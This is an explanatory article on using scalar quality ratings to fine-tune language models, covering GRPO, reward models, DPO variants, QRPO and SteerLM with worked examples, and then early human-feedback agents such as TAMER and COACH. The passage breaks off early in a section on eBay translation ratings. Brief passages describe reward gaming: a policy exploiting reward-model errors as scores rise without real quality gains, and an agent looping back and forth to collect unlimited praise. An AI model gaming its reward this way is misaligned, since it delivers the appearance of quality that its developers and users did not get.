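# Scalar quality scores as a training signal for language models: from human ratings to AI feedback

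## What is a scalar quality score, and how does it change a model?

A scalar quality score is a single number that rates the quality of one language model output on a stated scale. Suppose a user gives a model the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and the model writes four answers. Answer A wrongly claims that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, and a rater gives it 4 out of 10. Answer B is correct but uses the term "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it, and gets a 6. Answer C is correct and simple but lacks some detail, and gets a 7. Answer D explains in plain words that air scatters blue light more than red, and gets a 9. Developers can train the model on such scores so that it writes more answers like D and fewer like A.

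Instead of scoring A and D, the rater could have compared them. A comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. The result "D beats A" doesn't show how far apart the answers are or whether either is any good. The scores 9 and 4 show both if the rater uses the scale consistently, which is hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback on a single output has no built-in reference point, so consistency depends entirely on the rater. In a comparison, the other output serves as the reference point.

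A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine these probabilities. Reinforcement learning is one way to fine-tune. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions; here the policy is the model in training. Each output receives a number, the reward, and training changes the policy to raise the average reward.

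The simplest method uses the rater's score directly as the reward. This is usually impractical with human raters. Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons: people would have to score outputs constantly, training would stall until they finished, and consistent scores are difficult to produce. Training can also require a very large number of scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the company DeepSeek, used about 144,000 questions in its training run and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass through the questions would require more than nine million scores.

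Developers therefore tend to collect a limited number of human judgments and use them to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any output. The judgments can be ratings or comparisons, which require different training methods, but either way the reward model produces a single number per output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the purpose of a reward model as creating a scalar signal for reinforcement learning to optimise. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the comparisons or scores instead of people. Both terms are used whether the judgments are ratings or comparisons. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, "RLHF" at first meant learning from relative judgments such as comparisons, but it now also covers learning from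 scalar scores.

### What kind of number a rating is

Training does arithmetic on ratings, so it matters whether the gaps between them have meaning. On an ordinal scale, only the order does. A 9 is better than a 7, but the ratings don't show by how much, just as finishing places in a race don't show the time between runners. On an interval scale, equal gaps also represent equal differences in quality, so the step from 6 to 7 is the same improvement as the step from 8 to 9.

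Machine-written text is usually evaluated by asking people to rate it from 1 to 5 and averaging the results. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that such a scale is ordinal, meaning its numbers only rank the texts. Averaging them assumes that every rater perceived every step as equally large, which nobody can verify. They cite an earlier survey of 38 papers that used these scales, in which 31 treated the ratings as interval data, with equal steps between numbers, and only one justified doing so. Standardising each rater's scores (subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation) does not fix this, because it rescales every step by the same factor. If a rater felt that the step from 1 to 2 was larger than the step from 2 to 3, the standardised scores still treat the two as equal.

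Even when the steps on a scale are equal, average ratings can rank two models incorrectly, because a coarse scale loses information. Suppose a rater perceives quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. Model X always writes answers worth 2.9, and each gets a 3. Half of model Y's answers are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. X is better on average, 2.9 against 2.6, but Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such reversals can occur when two systems are close in quality, which they note is common because new systems often improve only slightly on old ones.

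*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues against averaging ordinal data and recounts nearly a century of debate about it across several disciplines. Others accept the flaw and average anyway. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which concerns the automatic scoring of text, gives the example of a four-step scale on which one judge picks "disagree" and another "strongly agree". Their average is "agree", which neither judge chose. The paper still suggests that averaged and separate views are both useful in practice. That is reasonable for reporting results, since researchers can publish the separate ratings next to the mean. But a training method that subtracts an average score relies on the assumption that the steps on the scale are equally spaced.

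### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a widely used method of this kind, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Its scores came from a reward model, but the arithmetic is the same for any source of scores. The model first writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer receives a score. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

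Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The scores of the four answers about the sky have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2.5 | −1.39 | 25% | 21.7% |
| B | 6 | −0.5 | −0.28 | 25% | 24.2% |
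| C | 7 | +0.5 | +0.28 | 25% | 25.6% |
| D | 9 | +2.5 | +1.39 | 25% | 28.6% |

The last two columns are for a toy model that can give only these four answers and starts out equally likely to give each. One small step multiplies each probability by e raised to the power of 0.1 times the advantage, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The 0.1 is the step size, which the developer chooses. A real model has practically unlimited possible answers, and training cannot set their probabilities directly. For each sampled answer, training works out which small change in the parameters would make that answer more probable, multiplies that change by the advantage, and adds up the results. A negative advantage reverses the direction of the change. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a good sentence in answer A loses probability along with the false claim about the sea.

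All four raw scores are positive, so without subtracting the mean, the update would push up the probability of every sampled answer, including A, and lower that of answers the model happened not to sample. These accidental effects cancel out over very many samples because probabilities must sum to 1. Lambert shows that subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates much less noisy. The group mean also depends slightly on the answer being scored, since it includes that answer's score, but his formulas show that using the mean of the other answers instead would only multiply every difference by a constant, 4/3 for a group of four. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline by training a separate model about the same size as the policy. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it doesn't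 need that extra model.

Subtracting the mean causes a problem when scores are merely ordinal, meaning that only their order is informative, because the result also depends on the gaps between them. A second rater might rank the four answers in the same order but score them 1, 2, 3 and 10. The mean is now 4, so C sits one point below it and loses probability, whereas the first rater's scores raised C's probability.

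### Generous raters and inconsistent ones

If every score rises by one point, the answers have 5, 7, 8 and 10. The mean rises to 7.5, so the differences from it are still −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The standard deviation and the update are also unchanged. A rater who is uniformly generous or harsh therefore does no harm within a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of a rater who uses only a narrow part of the scale. Scores of 5, 6, 6.5 and 7.5 have gaps half as wide as the originals but produce identical advantages.

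This protection ends at the top of the scale. A rater who wants to add four points to every score has to stop at 10, so the scores become 8, 10, 10 and 10. Answer B's score is now above the mean and equal to D's, and the model learns to avoid A but not how the other three differ. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, a problem that *RePO* (2025) associates with tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

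Inconsistent scoring does more damage. If only B gets the extra point, the scores are 4, 7, 7 and 9. The mean is 6.75, and B moves from half a point below average to a quarter of a point above it, which reverses the direction of the update for that answer. Splitting the answers between raters can have the same effect. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe two people using a scale from 0 to 100, where one gives only scores from 0 to 10 and the other only scores from 90 to 100. If each of them scored two of the four answers, the update would mostly reflect which rater scored which answer.

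Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate the effect of a stray point. If the scores are 7, 7, 7 and 8, the standard deviation is only 0.43, so the answer with an 8 gets an advantage of 1.73, even if the rater gave the extra point on a whim. That is more than D got for beating its group by 2.5 points. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this scaling gives extra weight to questions whose scores hardly vary, and proposed leaving the division out. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more extreme case from recommender models, where the reward was the share of responders who had named an item. Under per-group scaling, an item named by one responder in 40 could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with this reward diverged. Another, on a different model and with a control on length, trained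 normally, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

Even with careful raters, scoring against the group doesn't teach the model whether a score is good in absolute terms. Answer A lost probability with its 4, but in a group with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the mean is 2 and the same 4 gets the largest increase. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a real risk when a language model supplies graded, poorly calibrated scores for tasks that have a right answer, especially early in training, when most attempts fail. They therefore set a minimum for the baseline. With a minimum of 6, the answer that scored 4 is two points below the baseline and loses probability, however low the other scores are. In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to rate the correctness of candidate solutions in mathematics or programming, and training with the minimum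 carried over better from one field to the other than ordinary GRPO did. But this method needs a score below which an answer counts as wrong, and it isn't obvious what that score should be for an explanation of the sky written for a child.

Thousands of such steps can move a policy far from the model it started as, so developers often add a KL penalty. They subtract from the training objective a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that this helps keep the policy's outputs among the kinds on which the reward model is accurate, and so limits over-optimisation, in which the measured score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. Lambert notes that many developers remove the penalty when they train models on problems with checkable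 answers, where a fixed rule assigns the score and there is no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

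## How can a set of ratings be used to fine-tune a language model?

To train a model on a fixed set of ratings, developers can train a reward model to predict the ratings, turn them into comparisons, train on only the highest-rated answers, or put the rating into the prompt. These methods use different parts of the information in a set of scores, such as 4, 6, 7 and 9 for answers A, B, C and D.

### Predicting the ratings

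The most direct method trains a regression reward model, which learns to reproduce the ratings. For a prompt x, an answer y and a rating s, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

where r(x, y) is the reward model's prediction. If the model predicts 5 for answer A and 9 for answer D, A contributes (5 − 4)² = 1 to the total and D contributes nothing. When raters disagree, the average rating minimises the squared error. An answer that half the raters score 5 and half score 7 therefore gets a prediction near 6.

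The trained reward model then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) did this at NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2*. Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model predicted all five ratings. For PPO, the team combined three of the predictions into one reward: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a test of reward models. So the weights, which affect what the policy learns, don't come from the raters.

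A regression reward model preserves the order of the four answers, the gaps between them and their level on the scale. It also relies on the disputed assumption that all steps on the scale are equal, because training penalizes a one-point error equally whether it falls between 4 and 5 or between 8 and 9.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

Developers can avoid that assumption by keeping only the order. Four distinct scores give six pairs: D beats A, B and C; C beats A and B; and B beats A. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs. It gives each answer a score r and computes the probability that one answer beats another from the difference:

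P(D beats A) = σ(r(D) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

If the two predicted scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer's predicted score is two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The formula treats D and A, whose ratings differ by five points, the same as C and B, whose ratings differ by one. The second rater from the earlier example, who scored the answers 1, 2, 3 and 10, would produce the same six pairs.

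Gaps between Bradley-Terry scores can still be meaningful, but the information about their size comes from disagreement between raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every answer has a fixed true value, each rater perceives it with some bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on two answers follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution. If 73% of raters prefer C to B, the implied gap is one point. A single set of ratings has no such percentages because it compares C with B only once, so the reward model can only infer the gap from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

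Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers in the right order, because its purpose is to identify good ones. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for reinforcement learning, where the update also depends on the size of the differences between scores.

Bradley-Terry scores also don't measure absolute quality. Wang and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer2* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all comparisons between those answers unchanged. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another, which they say makes training harder. The problem is probably small in reinforcement learning, where an offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out.

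### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on pairs directly. It starts from the goal of raising the reward under a KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The toy model gives each of the four answers a 25% chance. With a β of 2.5, the final probabilities for A to D would be 7%, 16%, 24% and 53%. With the second rater's scores, D would get 89%.

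For a real model, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Let h(y) = log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. The difference between two rewards is then β times the difference between their values of h. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

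loss = −log σ(β × [h(better) − h(worse)])

Training makes the better answer in each pair more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was at the start. Initially, h is zero for every answer, so all six pairs have equal influence. D wins three pairs and gets three pushes up. C wins two and loses one, for a net of one push up. B gets a net of one push down, and A gets three pushes down. Training on every pair therefore replaces the scores with evenly spaced ranks, at least in the first step.

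In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues made DPO pairs from their human ratings by treating the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as the better one. They discarded ties, which left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,000 training prompts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that when raters compared the same answers directly, they consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. It also reports that Bradley-Terry models trained on pairs derived from ratings were weaker in early experiments.

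DPO can also penalize a good answer, as in the pair of D and C, where training makes C less probable although it is correct and simple. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that contrasting two answers makes sense only when one is good and the other poor. If both are good, the model should imitate both, but the comparison doesn't show whether they are. The loss also depends only on a difference, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the worse one drops faster. That probability then shifts to answers that nobody rated.

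### Using the size of the gap

Researchers have changed both losses to make use of how much better one answer is. Wang and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested two versions of the Bradley-Terry loss, where m is the strength of the preference:

margin loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

In their data, m was a human judgment from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), but it can also be the difference between two ratings, which is 5 for D and A. With the margin loss, D's predicted score has to be five points above A's before the loss falls to 0.69, the value the loss without a margin has when the two scores are equal. With the scaled loss, D against A counts five times as much as C against B, as if the pair appeared five times in the data.

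Applying the same weights to DPO changes the first step as follows:

| Answer | Score minus mean | Net push, equal pairs | Net push, pairs weighted by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | −3 | −10 |
| B | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| C | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| D | +2.5 | +3 | +10 |

Each answer's weighted push is exactly four times the difference between its score and the mean score. Weighting every pair by its score gap therefore restores the differences that GRPO computes before it divides by the standard deviation. It also restores the assumption that the steps on the rating scale are equal. The match with GRPO holds only at the start of training, because a pair loses influence as the policy separates its two answers.

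In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the scaled loss reached 92.7% accuracy on RewardBench, against 91.5% for both the ordinary and the margin loss. Regression performed about as well as the scaled loss. Policies trained with the three corresponding forms of DPO differed little, scoring 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers.

Another option is to set the desired gap as a target. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, give a general formula that minimises the distance between two quantities:

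β × [h(y₁) − h(y₂)]  and  η × [s₁ − s₂]

Training moves the gap that the policy implies towards a target, which is the score gap multiplied by a constant η. With η = 1, the target is 5 for D against A and 1 for C against B. Once the policy reaches the target, training stops pushing the two answers apart. DPO is the case where every target is infinite, so its loss never stops falling. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method, gives every pair the same finite target.

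Training on the right gap does not guarantee a better policy. In a controlled test by Sun and colleagues, the form of the loss mattered more than whether it contained the gap. A large reward model supplied all the scores and served as the true judge of quality. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat the starting model 70.5% of the time. Training it to match the gap gave a win rate of 69.1% when the loss measured the distance between implied win probabilities, and only 63.3% when it used a squared difference.

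Viano and colleagues report a clearer benefit. Their main method, Ratings DPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss, which gives it the same form as a margin loss. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, and evaluated each on two benchmarks. Ratings DPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. It is unclear why a margin helped here but made no difference in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, since the studies used different models and kinds of feedback.

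They also give a theoretical reason to collect the gaps between ratings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that is five points better wins 99.3% of comparisons and one that is eight points better wins 99.97%. Telling these answers apart takes a huge number of comparisons, whereas a rating shows the difference immediately. In their proofs, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards when a method uses only comparisons, but polynomially when accurate ratings are available.

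Because ratings are often inaccurate, the team tested the method with the scores of the better and worse answers swapped in up to 30% of the training pairs. Performance fell quickly when the rating gap had a heavy weight but hardly changed when the weight was lighter. A second version of the method adds a separate rating term to the DPO loss, so it can also use pairs without ratings. This version beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

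### Keeping only the best answers

The simplest methods use the scores only to decide which answers to keep. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The toy model gives answer D 25% of the time. If it writes four answers independently and returns the best, it gives D 68% of the time and A less than 1% of the time. This requires no training, but users have to wait for n answers to every prompt. To avoid this delay, developers can use the selected answers for supervised training, which raises the probability of each token in those answers.

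Developers can also keep every answer above a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the model would train on C and D and treat them as equally good. A threshold works only if a given score means the same thing on every prompt, as it does with regression reward models. Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that Bradley-Terry scores can only rank answers to the same prompt. Scores from their best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, with no point in that range that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

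Filtering discards the bad answers, so the model doesn't learn what to avoid, and the best available answer may still be worse than the model's own. Both problems appear in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferred answers from each of two datasets. The test was AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers with those of a reference model. On Magpie-Air, whose answers came from a stronger model, training raised the length-adjusted win rate from 18.1% to 23.0%. On UltraFeedback, whose answers were mostly worse than the model's own, the win rate fell to 9.8%. DPO, which also learns from the rejected answers, reached 39.4% with the UltraFeedback prompts. However, most methods did best on those prompts when trained on newly generated answers, so part of DPO's advantage over filtering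 may come from better data.

### Learning from single scores without pairs

Matrenok and colleagues developed quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) to use an absolute score for each answer while keeping the simplicity of DPO. With a single answer, Z no longer cancels, and estimating it from samples is infeasible because a few rare answers with very high rewards dominate the sum. For normally distributed rewards and a β of 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

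Their solution is to replace each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's own answers that score no higher. If A, B, C and D are the reference answers, their quantiles are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When there are many possible scores, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like, and Z has an exact value of β(e^(1/β) − 1). The policy can then learn from one answer at a time by minimising

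loss = (quantile − β log Z − β × h(y))²

When β is 0.1, the target probability for an answer at the top of the reference model's range is ten times its original probability. The factor is about 0.8 at the 75th percentile and 0.07 at the median. These targets approximate best-of-n selection with n = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here.

QRPO uses absolute scores but discards the sizes of the gaps between them, so scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 give the same quantiles as 4, 6, 7 and 9. It still records how an answer ranks among the model's own answers, which a comparison of two answers doesn't show. QRPO therefore raises the probability of two excellent answers, while DPO would lower the probability of one of them.

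The researchers compared QRPO with DPO and two other methods that learn from pairs, training 225 models with each. On programming problems, scored by the share of tests a program passed, the starting model scored 20.9%. QRPO raised this to 32.7% and DPO to 30.2%, while supervised training on correct programs lowered it to 18.8%. In general chat, QRPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate with Llama on both datasets, but with a Mistral model it was level with or barely ahead of the best alternative. DPO also learned to favour longer answers more than QRPO did, even though its pairs came from the scores of the same reward model, which was designed to avoid favouring length. The researchers suspect that converting the scores to pairs lost this correction.

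### Putting the score in the prompt

SteerLM, a method developed at NVIDIA (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), includes the score in the model's input. Applied to the four answers about the sky, it would train the model to write A when the prompt includes "quality:4" and D when it includes "quality:9". A user who wants a good answer then puts "quality:9" in the prompt. Bad answers are useful as examples of low-scoring text, and training doesn't directly lower any answer's probability.

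The method has four steps:

1. Developers train a model on human ratings to predict several attributes, such as quality, humour and toxicity.
2. That model labels other datasets. The original work used it on about 349,000 conversations that had no attribute ratings.
3. A new model learns to write each answer from the prompt and its labels.
4. The new model writes answers with quality set to the maximum, the predictor scores them, and the model trains again on these answers with the scores they actually received.

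SteerLM keeps the level of each score but treats it as a label. The training loss doesn't subtract scores, so the distance between a 7 and a 9 doesn't matter. However, nothing forces the answer to match the requested label. *HelpSteer2* therefore introduced SteerLM 2.0, which samples ten answers per prompt and favours those most likely, according to the reward model, to have the requested ratings. Wang and colleagues got better answers by requesting 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 for complexity and verbosity, rather than the maximum for every attribute.

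Training can also go wrong by moving the model far from its starting point. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that this happened with its own implementation of SteerLM but not with DPO.

### Raters with different scales

All these methods need to correct for strict and generous raters. The usual statistical method is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation.

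Suppose a strict rater, whose scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, gives answer C a 7. A generous rater, whose scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, gives answer B an 8. B has the higher raw score. Standardising subtracts each rater's mean and divides by that rater's standard deviation, so C gets (7 − 5) ÷ 2 = 1 and B gets (8 − 8) ÷ 1 = 0, which puts C ahead. This corrects for differences in strictness and in how widely raters spread their scores. But it requires many scores from each rater, and the raters must have seen answers of similar quality. If one rater received the best answers, subtracting that rater's mean would erase a real difference in quality.

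Dong and colleagues rely on the attribute predictor instead. It is trained on everyone's ratings without information about who gave them, so its scores reflect an average level of strictness. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 raters. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt in sequence, and each answer received at least three ratings. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped prompts where large differences remained. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, measured by quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. Clearer guidelines contributed to this rise, but removing disagreements also raises agreement automatically.

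How much the correction matters depends on the method:

| Method | Effect of raters' differing scales | Use of bad answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression reward model, then reinforcement learning | Adds noise to predictions | Teach the reward model what to score low | Writing and scoring new answers throughout training |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, then reinforcement learning | None if one rater scored both answers | Serve as the losing side of pairs | Same as for regression |
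| DPO | None if one rater scored both answers | Lose probability | Training on a fixed dataset |
| Losses that use the gap | Raters with a wide spread count more | Lose probability according to the gap | Same as for DPO |
| Threshold, then supervised training | Strict raters' good answers disappear | Discarded | Lowest of all |
| QRPO | Little if one scorer rates everything | Lose probability | A few extra scored answers per prompt |
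| SteerLM | Blurs the labels | Serve as examples of low scores | Training a predictor first |

### Direct comparisons of the methods

*HelpSteer2* uses the same set of human ratings for three of these methods, all with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Language models judged the answers on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, while TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
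|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| DPO on pairs from ratings | 8.04 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 41.8% |
| PPO with a regression reward model | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.2% | 39.9% |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2% | 31.1% | 39.3% |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 39.1% |

No method scores best on every benchmark. Most of the differences on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are within the margin of error, and the clearest change is PPO's drop on TruthfulQA. The researchers suspect this is because their training prompts included few multiple-choice questions. The runs differed in data as well as method, since SteerLM used the reward model to label a separate set of conversations.

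Reinforcement learning did much better in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which used human comparisons as well as ratings to train a stronger reward model. REINFORCE, a simple method that uses the average score of the other sampled answers as its baseline, scored 85.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 58.6% for PPO and at most 53% for any version of DPO. Some of this lead may reflect style, because a language model judged the answers and the REINFORCE model's answers were nearly 50% longer than those of the DPO models.

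The advantage depends on the reward model. In controlled tests by Sun and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on new answers scored by the true judge beat its starting version 85.7% of the time. With a reward model trained on the judge's comparisons in place of the judge, the figure fell to 52.9%, barely better than no training. DPO, which used comparisons from the same judge without a separate reward model, reached 81.7%.

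## What happened when people's scores were the training signal?

Between 2008 and 2019, researchers used people's scores to train game-playing programs, robots, translation systems and summarisers. Some improved quickly and others not at all. The models were far weaker than today's language models, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the experiments exposed problems that affect any method of training on human scores.

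### Agents trained by a watching person

The early work studied agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) let a person train an agent by watching it act and giving it numerical rewards. Their Tetris agent cleared more than 50 lines per game by its third game, and they report that it learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a trainer. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented the method as a way to avoid large numbers of costly trials in fields such as driving and finance.

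In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict what score the trainer would give each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Predicting the score is the same idea as a regression reward model. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent ignores future rewards, which *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as a discount factor of 0. The agent can ignore them if the trainer has already considered where an action leads and scored it accordingly.

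Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, applied the method to the Atari game Bowling, where the agent sees only the pixels on the screen. They replaced TAMER's simple linear model of the trainer with a neural network and trained it on this loss:

loss = w × (predicted score − trainer's score)²

The weight w accounts for human reaction time. The game runs at about 20 frames per second, so by the time a trainer responds, the agent has taken many more actions. Warnell and colleagues applied each score to the actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds before it and gave all others a weight of zero. A narrower window, suggested in an earlier TAMER paper, worked less well, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell before they judged a throw.

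Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 scores. Six of the nine agents learned to play better than their own trainers, and on average the agents also outplayed a professional game tester. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, which learned from the game's own points, made no progress in the same 15 minutes. People can evidently judge a throw better than they can make one, and researchers who train language models on human scores hope the same is true of writing. However, Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, in which the falling pins show the result of each throw a few seconds later. People who rate explanations or translations have no such visible result to help them.

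### Is a score a reward or a comment on progress?

TAMER assumes that a trainer always gives the same action in the same situation roughly the same score. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that this is false in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route without crossing a forbidden area. After every step, workers gave a score on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

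The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden area, some saw an alright dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The first step of that round was therefore identical for everyone, but the scores were not:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median score |
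|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Suppose the four answers about the sky have true values of 4, 6, 7 and 9. If the model almost always writes A, the advantage of B is 6 − 4 = +2. Once the model almost always writes D, the advantage of B is 6 − 9 = −3. A trainer who gives such scores will praise a mediocre answer at first and criticise it later. Praise for D will also fade to zero as the model writes it more often, because D stops being better than the model's average.

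Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer's score where the advantage normally goes:

change in parameters = step size × trainer's score × direction that makes the action more probable

Unlike GRPO, COACH doesn't subtract an average score, on the assumption that the trainer has already done so mentally.

Treating such scores as a fixed reward can cause two problems. First, if a trainer praises every step towards the goal but doesn't punish steps away from it, an agent that maximises its total reward over time can earn unlimited praise by walking back and forth. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such loops led to unintended behaviour. Second, praise can weaken the behaviour it was meant to reinforce. TAMER has this second problem, although it avoids the loops by ignoring future rewards.

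The researchers demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid button presses that added up to a large score, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it with a single press, and it then drove forward. Suppose TAMER had learned to predict a score of 10 for staying and 5 for driving. A new score of 1 for staying lowers the first prediction, and once it falls below 5, driving has the higher predicted score. With COACH, any positive score makes the rewarded action more probable.

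COACH learned all five behaviours that the team tried to teach the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The comparison favours COACH, because the only trainer was a member of the research team who deliberately used the teaching strategies COACH was designed for. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour whether trainers score actions by their immediate reward, by whether they match the desired policy, or by their advantage, which is the kind of feedback COACH was built for. They proposed a variant that they prove converges in all three cases.

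This problem is smaller when people rate a fixed batch of texts, because they don't watch the model change. It could grow again if developers collect ratings over many months from users whose expectations rise as the model improves. The same answer might then get a 9 in the first month and a 6 in the last, and a regression reward model would learn to predict a score in between.

### Star ratings from online shoppers

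Translation was one of the first language tasks where researchers trained on real people's scores. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used ratings from the shopping site eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers could view the original title and rate the translation from one to five stars. The team collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles averaged five stars.

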